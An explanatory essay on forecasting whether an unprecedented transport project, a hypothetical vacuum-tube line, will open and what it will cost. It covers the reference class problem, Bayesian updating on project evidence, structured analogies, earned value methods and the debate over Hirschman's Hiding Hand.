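Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals succeed. Enthusiasts remember eight of the successes and four of the failures, so they put the success rate at 67%. Critics remember two successes and 38 failures, so they put it at 5%. Both groups remember these outcomes correctly, but the enthusiasts are much further from the true rate of 10%, since no estimate can be more than ten points too low. Critics can make larger errors when success is more common. If half of all proposals succeeded and critics remembered the same shares of successes and failures as before, they would put the rate at about 32%.

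The cases that matter are missing, and checking the others more carefully does not recover them. It is better to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as an order book, a register of planning applications or a set of old announcements. The Federal Permitting Dashboard's *Washington D.C. to Baltimore Loop Project* page, for instance, still lists the tunnel and marks its review as paused. The Boring Company's own projects page covers its Las Vegas tunnels and two test tracks and describes each as complete or under construction, so a completion rate calculated from that page would include no failures.

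## Choosing comparison projects when there is no close precedent

A completion rate depends on which proposals the forecaster counts, and two people who know the same history can choose different ones. Any project belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### One project, many rates

The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in the nineteenth century with John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. Smith's chance of living to 61 looks much better when estimated from the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen than from those of people with consumption. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

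Suppose a start-up wants to build a 100 km passenger line in a vacuum tube. It has a short test track but no permission or finance. Among the 14 well-known proposals for unconventional transport, from maglev trains to Concorde, the success rate falls as the class narrows:

| Class | Proposals | Carried passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Unconventional transport | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Unconventional transport from start-ups | 5 | 1 (20%) |
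| Vacuum tubes | 2 | 0 |

Each narrower class contains closer matches but fewer of them. The last class is almost useless because, even if each vacuum-tube project had a 43% chance of opening, two in a row would both fail to open about one time in three.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects the rival accounts of probability as well as the frequency account, though many people think it affects only the latter. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief must still decide which evidence to base it on, such as the record of railways or that of start-ups. An account that lets people believe anything, as long as their beliefs are consistent, avoids the question but gives no reason to rely on the resulting probability.

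Hájek answers that every probability depends on a condition. The tube has a 43% chance given that it is unconventional transport, and a 20% chance given that it is unconventional transport proposed by a start-up. These figures don't conflict, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to act on. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a probability a degree of belief must still decide which facts about the patient matter.

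Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the reference class problem is easier for people who make many predictions. If two methods disagree about hundreds of road schemes, a transport ministry can wait and see which does better, but it can't do that for a single vacuum-tube transport line. Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone cannot settle a single case. A forecaster who must still give a number should state which reference class it came from, so that others can dispute the choice.

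### What each class can answer

The start-up's plan assumes a base cost of £5 billion, eight years to opening and 10 million passengers a year. High-speed railways, long tunnels, new transport technologies and transport start-ups are reasonable comparisons. The UK government's 2020 study has no separate figures for high-speed lines or long tunnels, so the table gives figures for its broader classes. Where there are two figures, the first is the median and the second is the P80.

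| Class | Opened | Cost | Years to opening | Passengers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | No record | £5.95bn, £8.0bn | 9.6, 12.9 | 7.0m, 3.6m |
| Bridges and tunnels | No record | £6.0bn, £8.1bn | 8.3, 11.2 | 8.6m, 5.3m |
| New transport technologies | 6 of 14 | £7.9bn to over £20bn | About 14 | No usable record |
| Transport start-ups | 2 of 33 | No usable record | No usable record | No usable record |

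Each new-technology figure is based on a single project. The lower cost uses the Chuo maglev's 58% increase, which excludes the latest price rises, and the higher cost uses Morgantown's fourfold increase, which includes inflation. The 14-year figure assumes a delay of about six years, like Concorde's. The start-up figure covers the 23 Boring Company projects that ElonX had listed by July 2022 and the ten routes that Hyperloop One chose in 2017.

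The P80 budgets based on rail and tunnel projects differ by only £100 million. This agreement is weak evidence that either budget is right. Both classes consist mainly of projects using proven technology, both leave out abandoned projects, and the same consultancy compiled both, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. Tunnels are also a poor guide to passenger numbers, because the British study counts the vehicles that use them, and drivers don't have to trust a new kind of transport.

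The classes differ most in their completion rates. If three in ten finished lines stay within their cost estimates, as in the British study's international rail data, the tube's chance of both opening and staying within its estimate is 13% using the new-technology class (0.43 × 0.3) and about 2% using the start-up class (0.06 × 0.3). A forecaster with an extra week should therefore work on the completion lists rather than the uplift.

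Part of that gap comes from counting famous proposals in one class and bare announcements in the other. The start-up class also doesn't separate the failure of a company from the failure of its line. De Lesseps's company went bankrupt, but others later finished the Panama Canal, so the class is more relevant to an investor in the start-up than to a city that could hire another builder.

### Testing whether two classes belong together

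Statistical tests can help decide whether to merge two classes, but they need finished projects of both kinds, measured in the same way. The British study compared 94 bridges with 75 tunnels, using a test that ranks all the results together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were really alike, was 0.40 for cost, 1.00 for time and 0.62 for use. All three were above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study kept bridges and tunnels in one class.

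A high p-value may only mean that there are too few cases to detect a difference. All six British bridges and tunnels in the study overran, but comparing their costs with those of foreign ones gave a p-value of 0.09. Suppose that four in five British projects really do overrun by more than the world median, which would be a large difference. A simpler test that counts how many of the six are above that median would give a significant result only if all six were, and the chance of that is 26%.

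The consultants recommended British figures for roads but world figures for bridges and tunnels, although the main test gave almost the same p-value for cost in both cases (0.08 for roads). Three other tests had found a clear difference between British roads and the world's, and the British data included about 200 road projects. For bridges and tunnels, the British median overrun was 31 percentage points above the world's, compared with only two points for roads, but six British projects were too few to estimate a P80. Both decisions were sensible, but they depended on the amount of data as well as on how different the projects were.

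Pooling projects from different countries can hide real differences between them. The median British railway carried 4% fewer passengers than forecast, against 30% fewer for the whole international group. Because there were 14 British projects and the difference had a p-value of 0.053, the consultants used the international figures and planned to test again when they had more data.

Nobody can run such a test on vacuum tubes until several have opened. Before then, the test could show at most whether the older classes resemble one another.

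### Borrowing from other groups

Multilevel models avoid the choice between merging groups and separating them. Ansar and colleagues used one for their 245 dams, because dams in the same country tend to have similar results. In a simple version, the estimate for each group is a compromise between its own record and everyone's:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

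Here n is the number of projects in the group, and k is the variance of results within groups divided by the variance between groups. When the groups are countries, k is large if results vary much more within countries than between them.

Suppose the overall average overrun is 30%, one country averages 90%, and k is 6. If the country has built three dams, w is one-third and its estimate is 50%. If it has built 24, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 78%.

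A forecaster with cost records for enough technologies could group projects by technology instead of country. But no vacuum tube has been finished, so n and w are both 0 and the model returns the overall average. The model does give a more realistic range, because it also estimates how much technologies differ from one another. Its weakness is that it assumes a vacuum tube differs from older technologies only about as much as they differ from one another.

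According to Ansar and colleagues, the energy researchers Benjamin Sovacool and Christopher Cooper objected in 2013 that reference class forecasting captures the general risk of a class of projects but misses the risks of the particular project. They also doubted that it could warn accurately about rare megaprojects unlike any built before.

Ansar and colleagues answered the first objection with their model. From 36 possible explanations, they found two that predicted cost overruns: the planned construction time and the country's long-term inflation. Each extra year in the schedule added five or six percentage points to the overrun. They answered the second objection by saying that all statistical methods have trouble outside their data, that this doesn't make them useless, and that their own figures probably understate the risk. That is fair, but if the record of ordinary projects understates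 the risk of an unprecedented one, the rail P80 of £8 billion is closer to a minimum for the tube's budget than to a forecast.

### Scoring analogies

When there are too few cases for statistics, people argue from analogies. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a stricter method. Experts list past cases that resemble the new one, score each for similarity and record how it ended. Someone else turns the scores into a forecast by a fixed rule, so the experts can't adjust the result.

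In a test published in 2007, experts predicted the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. The results are encouraging, but these experts only had to choose from a few possible outcomes, whereas a project's cost has no upper limit.

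Suppose an expert scores four analogies for the tube line out of ten:

| Analogy | Similarity | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperloop One | 8 | No |
| Shanghai maglev | 6 | Yes |
| Munich maglev | 6 | No |
| Concorde | 3 | Yes |

Weighting each outcome by its score gives a 39% chance that the line will open (9 ÷ 23). Using only the closest analogy gives a forecast that it will never open. If the expert cuts the Shanghai line's score to 3 because a government wanted that line, the weighted chance drops to 30%.

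Experts mostly recall famous cases, and they know how those cases turned out when they score their similarity to the new project. An expert who likes the tube can find many similarities between it and Shanghai. It would be better for one person to take the cases from a register and another to score written descriptions with the names and outcomes removed.

### Splitting the project into parts

Much of a vacuum-tube line is ordinary engineering. Suppose that £3.5 billion of the estimate is for land, foundations, viaducts and stations, and £1.5 billion is for the tube, pumps, airlocks and pods. With the average rail overrun of 30%, the familiar parts cost £4.55 billion. If the unfamiliar parts cost double their estimate, the total is £7.55 billion, or 51% over. If they cost four times their estimate, it is £10.55 billion, or 111% over. (Averages can be added up like this, but medians and P80s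 can't.)

This method needs an itemised estimate and a record for each familiar part. It limits the guesswork to £1.5 billion but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't account for how the parts fit together. A viaduct that is straight enough for a train may not be straight enough for a pod at several times the speed, in which case the viaduct is no longer a familiar part. Adding up costs can't give a completion rate either, because the failure of one essential part, such as the airlocks, can keep the whole line closed.

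In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, uses this kind of reasoning to defend the inside view. The post is a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic. The critic points out that engineers can calculate the properties of a bridge unlike any other, and that they landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. Plato answers that we trust such calculations because engineers have a long record of getting them right.

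Plato's answer is a useful test, but its results differ by question. Engineers are very good at predicting whether a bridge will stand up, but the median bridge or tunnel costs 20% more than they estimate. Concorde flew as its designers had promised, but almost no airline bought it. A detailed model of the tube is therefore more trustworthy on whether a pod will reach its speed than on what the line will cost or how many people will use it.

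### The argument over the outside view

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. He later added that people usually stick to the inside view even after a warning, and justify it by explaining why their own case is an exception.

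Flyvbjerg makes much the same argument about projects. He calls planners' habit of seeing their own project as unlike any other "uniqueness bias", and regards a claim of uniqueness as a warning sign because people who believe they have no precedents don't look for any. Such a claim is a good reason to question the start-up's managers, but it isn't evidence that precedents exist. Asking which parts of the line are unique, and who has built the rest, is better than rejecting the claim outright.

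Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) accepts the outside view for tasks that people repeat. It cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. Each new essay was much like their earlier ones. Yudkowsky objects to using the term "outside view" when the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another.

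Yudkowsky's example was a dispute about self-improving artificial intelligence. Hanson compared such AI with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as farming and industry. Another writer compared it with failed prophecies of a new world, and Yudkowsky said he could equally choose the origin of life. Each comparison implied a different future, and whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that their class had been the right one. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis".

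People can easily choose comparison projects for the vacuum tube that support the forecast they want. A promoter can call it a pipeline, which puts it with solar and wind farms among the projects least prone to extreme overruns. A critic can call it a sealed vessel that must never fail with people inside, and compare it with nuclear power stations, which overran by 120% on average.

Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. This is clearly risky for an engineering project, because the most detailed causal account available is usually the promoter's plan. Plato, a character in Yudkowsky's own dialogue, also argues that a poor estimate from past cases may still be the best one available, and Yudkowsky never quite answers this.

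Hanson replied in a comment on the 2010 post that he had never tried to end the discussion. He saw outside and inside views as lying on a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is well known, while inside views use hidden mechanisms and longer chains of inference. He thought the real issue was how well grounded each view is.

By that standard, the old classes are easier to justify for some questions about the tube than for others. A vacuum tube is physically very unlike a railway, but its cost overrun also depends on its planners, who are probably much like other planners. Kahneman and Tversky made this argument when they compared percentage errors across technologies. The argument is far weaker for completion, which depends on whether the tube works, whether a regulator approves it and whether anyone pays for it.

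Another objection is that the phrase "outside view" has become too vague to argue about. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, says people now use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias or simply distrusting anything that sounds strange. The experimental evidence for reference classes does not support all of these uses. Someone who says the tube will fail "on the outside view" may mean that only 6 of 14 such proposals opened, or just that the tube sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method instead, and keeping "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or loose similarities. By that definition, much of the evidence on whether the tube will be completed is analogy.

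As a milder remedy, *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) suggests using several reference classes and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

### A rule for choosing

A forecaster can't remove the choice of class, but can make it harder to rig:

1. **Fix the classes before looking up their rates.** Write down which projects belong in each class, where counting starts, which question the class will answer and how much weight it will get. Since everyone knows how Concorde ended, a general rule, such as every proposal in a certain register, is safer than a list of names.
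2. **Report several classes.** Give each rate with its number of cases, including the rates that nobody likes.
3. **Treat disagreement between the classes as uncertainty.** Averaging them into one figure and dropping the range would make the forecast look more precise than it is.

For the vacuum tube, the two classes with completion records give rates of 6% and 43%. A forecaster who had decided beforehand to weight them equally would start from about one in four and report the whole range. Both rates are below 50%, so a funder who wants at least an even chance needn't settle which class is better. If the funder would accept one in five, the classes alone can't decide the matter, and the funder needs evidence about this particular line.

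## Combining the base rate with evidence about the project

Facts about the vacuum-tube line can move its forecast away from the class rates of 6% and 43%. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment if the forecaster can estimate how often the same facts were true of earlier successes and of earlier failures.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest when written in odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

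new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of successes with the evidence ÷ share of failures with the evidence

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 5 in 100 proposals like the tube ever carry passengers, close to the rate for start-ups, and that the company has now built and run a full-scale prototype. Suppose also that four of the five successes (80%) and 19 of the 95 failures (20%) had done the same. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. Counting gives the same answer, since four of the 23 proposals with a prototype opened.

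Missing evidence also changes the estimate. Of the 77 projects that never had a full-scale prototype, one succeeded, so if the company gives up on building a prototype, its chance of success falls to 1 in 77, or about 1.3%.

The choice of class still matters after the evidence comes in:

| Starting chance (illustrative) | Starting odds | Chance after evidence with a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed for an even chance |
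|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4% | 99 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 17% | 19 |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | 41% | 5.7 |

Three forecasters who agree about the prototype but start from different base rates would still disagree about the line's chance of success. If a funder wants at least a 20% chance, only the forecaster who started from 15% would advise going ahead. A forecaster who gave the two reference classes equal weight would start from about 25% and now put the chance at 57%.

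Like ρ in Kahneman and Tversky's correction, the likelihood ratio determines how far evidence about one case should move a forecast away from the class average.

### What different evidence can show

Most promotional evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because failed ventures had it too. All 14 of the well-known unconventional proposals had a test track or prototype, so the ratio for having one is exactly 1 in that group. Early investment and a demonstration ride are also weak evidence, since Hyperloop One had both and failed.

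Permission and finance distinguish the successes much better. All six proposals that opened had both, and none of the seven that failed did. (The Chuo maglev, still under construction, is in neither group.) But the first Panama Canal company had both and still failed, so permission and finance don't make a project certain to open. The ratio calculated from these counts is infinite, which would imply certainty, so it must be too high.

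A common remedy is to add two imaginary projects to each group, one with the evidence and one without. The shares become 7 in 8 for successes and 1 in 9 for failures, which gives a ratio of about 8. Adding half a project of each kind instead gives a ratio of about 15. Starting from a 5% chance of success, these ratios raise the estimate to 30% and 44%, so 13 hand-picked cases leave a wide range of uncertainty.

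The table below ranks six kinds of evidence by how much they might say about whether the tube will open. The ratios are illustrative.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed finance for the whole line | Somebody has committed the money | Whether the money will be enough | 8 |
| Permits for the whole route | Regulators accept the plan | Whether anyone will pay for it | 5 |
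| Full-scale prototype | The parts work together at full size | The cost of a long line, and demand | 4 |
| Team's record on similar work | The team can finish such projects | Whether the new parts are similar enough | 2 |
| Independent cost check | The estimate is realistic | Whether anyone will fund the line at that price | 1.5 |
| Physical feasibility | The idea breaks no physical law | Nearly everything else | 1.1 |

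Physical feasibility is last because nearly every proposal that gets this far is feasible in principle. The calculation is still worth checking first, because proof that the tube could not work would be enough to forecast failure.

The value of each piece of evidence can depend heavily on its details. Finance counts for much less if the backers can easily withdraw, as most of Concorde's airline customers did. A cost check is worth less if the reviewers depend on the promoter for their information, as HS2's reviewers largely did. A full-scale test does not guarantee that later projects will be built. Germany's full-scale maglev test track was followed by one line that opened, in Shanghai, and two that the German government cancelled.

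The order would also change for predicting an overrun. An independent cost check is probably the most useful evidence for that. Signed finance is much less useful there, because the record of overruns includes only projects that somebody agreed to fund.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who has used a feature of a project to choose the reference class can't use it again as evidence. If the 5% base rate is for proposals that have a short test track, it already reflects the track, so having one is no reason to raise the estimate. The track would be new evidence only if the base rate came from a broader class that included proposals with only a drawing.

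Counting a feature twice is more tempting when the feature is impressive. At most about 95% of privately financed infrastructure projects in developing countries survive after signing contracts with finance in place. If a forecaster started from that rate and then applied a likelihood ratio of 8 for signed finance, the chance of success would rise to over 99%, even though the starting rate already accounted for the finance.

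Evidence can also overlap. Multiplying the illustrative ratios for finance and permits gives 40, which would raise the tube's chance of success from 5% to 68%. But lenders often require permits before they sign, so a project with finance usually has permits too, whether or not it later succeeds. The permit ratio should therefore compare successes with failures only among projects that already have finance. If all of those successes and 80% of those failures had permits, the permit ratio is 1.25 instead of 5. The combined ratio is then 10, and the chance of success is 34%.

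### Revising the forecast as stages pass

A completion rate measured from a later stage already accounts for a project having reached that stage. This is partly why the rate for nuclear reactors is higher when measured from the start of construction than from the order. The next table continues with the 100 illustrative proposals. One of the five successes opened without first building a full-scale prototype, so it is counted only in the first row.

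| Stage reached | Proposals | Later opened | Chance of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test track | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Full-scale prototype | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| Permission and finance as well | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Main construction finished | 5 | 4 | 80% |

If every successful project has to pass a stage, the likelihood ratio for passing it is 1 divided by the share of failed projects that also pass. Four of the 19 failed projects with a prototype went on to secure permission and finance, so the ratio for that step is 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75. If 17 of the 19 had done so, the ratio would be only 1.1, and passing the stage would be weak evidence that a project will succeed.

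Delay is also evidence. Suppose that, among proposals with a prototype, 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures had secured finance within five years. If the tube company still has no finance after five years, the ratio is 20 ÷ 90, or 0.22, and its chance of success falls from 17% to between 4% and 5%. Lacking finance in the first year would mean little, because few successful projects would have had it by then either.

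### Multiplying guesses

When there is no data on how often past projects completed each stage, people often list everything that must go right, guess a probability for each and multiply. This corrects the habit of dismissing small risks one at a time, but it can make the forecast much too low. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the project has a 35% chance. A cautious forecaster might guess 75% for each step, which looks reasonable for any single step, and get 6% for the project.

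Each probability should also assume that the project has passed all the earlier steps. Suppose that half of all companies are strong and have a 90% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half are weak and have a 30% chance. The average chance of passing the first stage is 60%, and multiplying five 60% chances together gives 8%. But most of the weak companies drop out early, so the average chance rises at each later stage. About 30% of the companies pass all five stages, and nearly all of those are strong.

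The list of steps may also leave out second chances. A regulator who refuses one route may accept another, and a government may step in when private money runs out. A forecaster can compare the product of the steps' probabilities with the completion rate for the reference class. If the product is far lower, the forecaster should be able to explain why this project is so much less likely to be completed than the others.

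### Tests on projects already under way

Most research on combining the two views concerns projects under construction, where managers can compare progress with the plan. The standard technique, earned value management, compares what a project has spent with the budgeted cost of the work it has finished. According to *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using Kalman filter*, versions of this technique that predict completion dates make large errors early in a project because they have little data. An estimate made before work began can help then.

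Ruggeri, in *A Bayesian approach to improving estimate to complete*, gives an example from an Italian oil and gas company. After 16 months of a planned 30, one offshore platform had cost $103.8 million for work budgeted at $97.5 million, an overrun of 6.5%. It was 36% complete instead of the planned 51%. Ruggeri's model begins with a weighted mixture of two forecasts:

starting forecast = ε × experts' forecast + (1 − ε) × record of similar projects

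It then updates the mixture with the project's own progress. For the platform, ε was only 0.2, because little of the work was complete and experts tend to be too optimistic early on. Here, too, the experts were more optimistic than the record supported.

Across three projects, the model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was about 11 percentage points for cost, compared with 41 for earned value management. For time, the errors were about 10 and 19 points. These are large improvements, but three projects is a very small sample, and the experts made simulated forecasts for projects that had already finished. Ruggeri also reports no comparison with forecasts based only on the record of similar projects, so we can't tell from the test how much the experts added.

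The model is least helpful for a project like the vacuum tube. Each reference class contained about six to eight projects of the same type, so the model has no record to use for a completely new project. It then sets ε to 1 and uses only the experts' judgment, which it otherwise discounts for early optimism. A broad class with a wide range of outcomes would be a better starting point than no class.

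Byung-cheol Kim and Kenneth Reinschmidt developed some of the best-known methods of this kind. Their 2009 paper, *Probabilistic Forecasting of Project Duration Using Bayesian Inference and the Beta Distribution*, combined a project's original schedule with its actual progress. Early in a project, their forecasts were much more accurate than earned value forecasts, and about as accurate as a detailed analysis of every activity. But the original schedule is itself an inside view, so the paper did not test the effect of adding an outside view.

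A 2011 method updates an inside-view estimate and an outside-view estimate separately as costs come in, then combines the two forecasts. The UK government's 2020 study cites this method as evidence that combined forecasts are more accurate. The study's summary refers to a bridge construction project, but its fuller account describes the bridge as hypothetical. The example can therefore show that the mathematics works, but not that the model's assumptions hold for real projects.

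Later work has much the same limitation. *Integrating risk assessment and actual performance for probabilistic project cost forecasting* (2015) uses numerical examples and simulations, and Cantor and Smart (2025) use examples to illustrate a method for combining cost-risk analysis with earned value data.

Some tests have used real projects. The UK government study describes work by Robert Bordley on eight car plants, in which a Bayesian combination of a reference class and a cost model had a smaller error than either alone. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared methods on 56 construction projects. Reference class forecasting beat both earned value management and Monte Carlo simulation, and it predicted costs best when the class came from the same company. In a later test on 23 projects,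 Batselier and Vanhoucke used past projects to decide how much weight to give recent progress. This reduced the average error by 14% for time and 22% for cost, compared with the best ordinary earned value method.

A company building its first vacuum tube has no reference class of similar projects. *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues) summarises a 2024 study of infrastructure projects, which found that reference class forecasting became the worst way to set a contingency when the class was not specific enough. Its own method uses software to group 90 megaprojects at the start, at the halfway point and at completion. A manager can then see which past projects a current one resembles as it develops, but the method doesn't produce an exact forecast.

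### When to move from the class to the details

The UK government study recommends moving from class-based uplifts to itemised risk estimates as the design matures, rather than combining the two with a formula. Early on, a list of risks would be mostly guesswork, but itemised estimates become more informative as the design develops. An experienced organisation can make the change sooner, but no earlier than the stage when planners compare the main options.

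The study also suggests investigating any gap between the two results. If the reference class implies a P80 budget of £8 billion for the tube and the company's own list of risks implies £6 billion, the company should explain the £2 billion difference. It may have left out some risks, or treated risks that tend to occur together as independent. In theory, a complete list based on unbiased data should give roughly the same budget as the class.

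This advice rests on a review of studies like those above, and nobody has compared projects that switched at different times. It also suits a road better than a first vacuum tube. The estimate for a mature road design draws on the costs of many earlier roads, while even the most detailed estimate for the tube would still include parts that nobody has built before. The company should therefore rely on the outside view for longer.

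### Base rates in forecasting tournaments

The largest experiments on people who use base rates come from political forecasting rather than engineering. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered volunteers in forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies, with questions such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training in base rates, updating and common biases. Each year, their scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers, on a measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

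The training taught several skills, so the gain can't all be due to base rates. In the first year, another group instead learned to examine assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and it improved just as much.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show how they had reasoned. Those who said they had used comparison classes were more accurate, but they chose when to use them, and past cases may be easier to find for easier questions. Chang and colleagues also found that people who made more forecasts per question did better. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the score averages each day's forecast and anyone who updates late can use more recent news.

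In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel, Tetlock and colleagues called the earlier evidence on comparison classes "far from decisive" because it relied on what people said about their own reasoning. They trained software to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. Forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 in one tournament and 0.32 in another. Even in the second tournament, the use of comparison classes accounted for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy.

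Better forecasters also tended to weigh conflicting arguments, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. This is consistent with combining a base rate with evidence about the case, but neither study tested whether starting from the base rate and then adjusting helps.

The tournaments offer little direct evidence about rare engineering projects. In the tournament with the 0.18 correlation, questions stayed open for 97 days on average, and only 15 of 399 concerned technology. Forecasters in these tournaments answered dozens of questions and could see their scores within about a year, whereas someone predicting whether the vacuum tube will open may wait more than a decade for a single result.

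## When poor odds are a reason to refuse

A forecaster can put the vacuum tube's chance of opening at 6% or 43%. With either figure, whether anyone should pay for it also depends on what success would be worth and what failure would cost.

### Odds and worth

As an illustration, suppose an investor can put £10 million into a new vehicle that has a 10% chance of returning twenty times the money and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose also that a government can build a £1 billion railway with a 70% chance of modest net benefits. Because railway costs have a fat tail, the other 30% of outcomes includes some very large losses.

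| Project | Outcome | Chance | Gain or loss | Chance × gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Success | 10% | +£190m | +£19m |
| Vehicle | Failure | 90% | −£10m | −£9m |
| Railway | Modest benefits | 70% | +£150m | +£105m |
| Railway | Moderate loss | 20% | −£200m | −£40m |
| Railway | Large loss | 8% | −£600m | −£48m |
| Railway | Extreme loss | 2% | −£2,000m | −£40m |

On average the vehicle gains £10 million and the railway loses £23 million, although the railway is seven times as likely to succeed. A forecaster who ignored the 2% case would expect the railway to gain £17 million.

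When failure returns nothing, the lowest acceptable chance of success is 1 divided by the return from success. A twentyfold return requires a chance of at least 5%, so the 6% rate for transport start-ups would just justify the vehicle. A project that returns £1.20 for every £1 spent, as officials in 2020 expected of HS2's first phase, would require a chance of at least 83%.

The twentyfold return is itself a forecast, and it usually comes from the promoter. If a realistic return is eightfold, the investor needs a 12.5% chance of success to break even, and should refuse because the actual chance is lower. An investor should also refuse if losing the £10 million would mean bankruptcy, however good the average return. But someone who can afford 20 such vehicles has an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, if their fates are independent, and one twentyfold return would recover the whole £200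 million.

### The Hiding Hand

Refusing projects with poor odds also means losing some that would have succeeded. The economist Albert Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, argued that planners underestimate their own ingenuity, so it helps if they also underestimate the difficulties, because otherwise they would never start. He thought this mattered most in poor countries, where planners had less experience of solving such problems.

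One of Hirschman's cases was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. It opened in 1953 and got about 85% of its raw material from nearby bamboo forests. A few years later the bamboo flowered and died, which happens once every 50 to 70 years. The dead stems fell apart on their way downriver to the mill. The managers imported pulp, then arranged to collect bamboo from villages across the region and began testing other fast-growing plants. Hirschman thought the crisis might leave the mill with more varied supplies than before.

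Suppose, for example, that a mill will cost £150 million and, thanks to its managers' ingenuity, bring benefits of £180 million. Planners who foresee the difficulties but not the ingenuity expect it to cost £150 million and bring benefits of only £120 million, so they refuse. Planners who foresee neither expect the same benefits but a cost of only £100 million, so they build the mill and end up £30 million ahead.

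Hirschman qualified the idea, writing that foresight would have been unfortunate in "some, though not all" of his cases, and that planners who need such self-deception are more likely to start projects that fail. He also saw that it biases planners towards projects whose difficulties are easy to overlook, such as factories, and away from farming schemes, whose difficulties are obvious. This is a poor basis for choosing, since hidden difficulties can be just as expensive as obvious ones.

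### Testing the idea

Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) reported the first statistical test of the Hiding Hand, using 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. He reasoned that if the Hiding Hand were typical, benefits would usually exceed their forecasts by a larger percentage than costs did. Instead, costs averaged 39% above forecast and benefits averaged 10% below. Only one project in five fitted Hirschman's pattern. One of these was a German light rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten, whose costs were 78% above forecast and whose benefits were 158% above.

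*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), by Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the opposite pattern, in which planners miss the difficulties and also overestimate their ability to solve them.

Flyvbjerg also criticised Hirschman's evidence. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects and admitted privately that he wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. The Karnaphuli mill went on to lose money throughout the 1970s.

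The test is good evidence that the Hiding Hand is not typical, but it can't show how often ignorance of the true cost leads to a worthwhile project. The one-in-five figure must come from the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits. The test also compares percentage errors, not total costs and benefits. Suppose a project should return £2 for every £1 spent, but costs 50% more than planned and brings exactly the forecast benefits. It counts against Hirschman, yet it still returns £1.33 for every £1 spent. Hirschman's argument also depends on which projects planners would have refused had they known the true cost, and the data don't include that.

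In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man and of ignoring unintended effects, problem-solving, and the costs and benefits over a project's whole life. In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, 13% were badly managed but successful, as Hirschman would expect, and 3% were badly managed and unsuccessful.

Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that these results came from project supervisors, who had each recalled a project and rated it from 1 to 7. People tend to remember outcomes as better than they were. Ika had also counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would produce more successes than failures. This uneven split is a less serious problem than biased memory because it is too small to explain the result. If Ika divided both ratings this way, random answers would put about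 24% of projects in Hirschman's group and 18% in the other, a much smaller gap than 13% to 3%.

On unintended effects, Flyvbjerg cited a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider economic effects, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% to a transport project's benefits. An extra 20% would raise the average railway in Flyvbjerg's data from 66% of its forecast benefits to only 79%.

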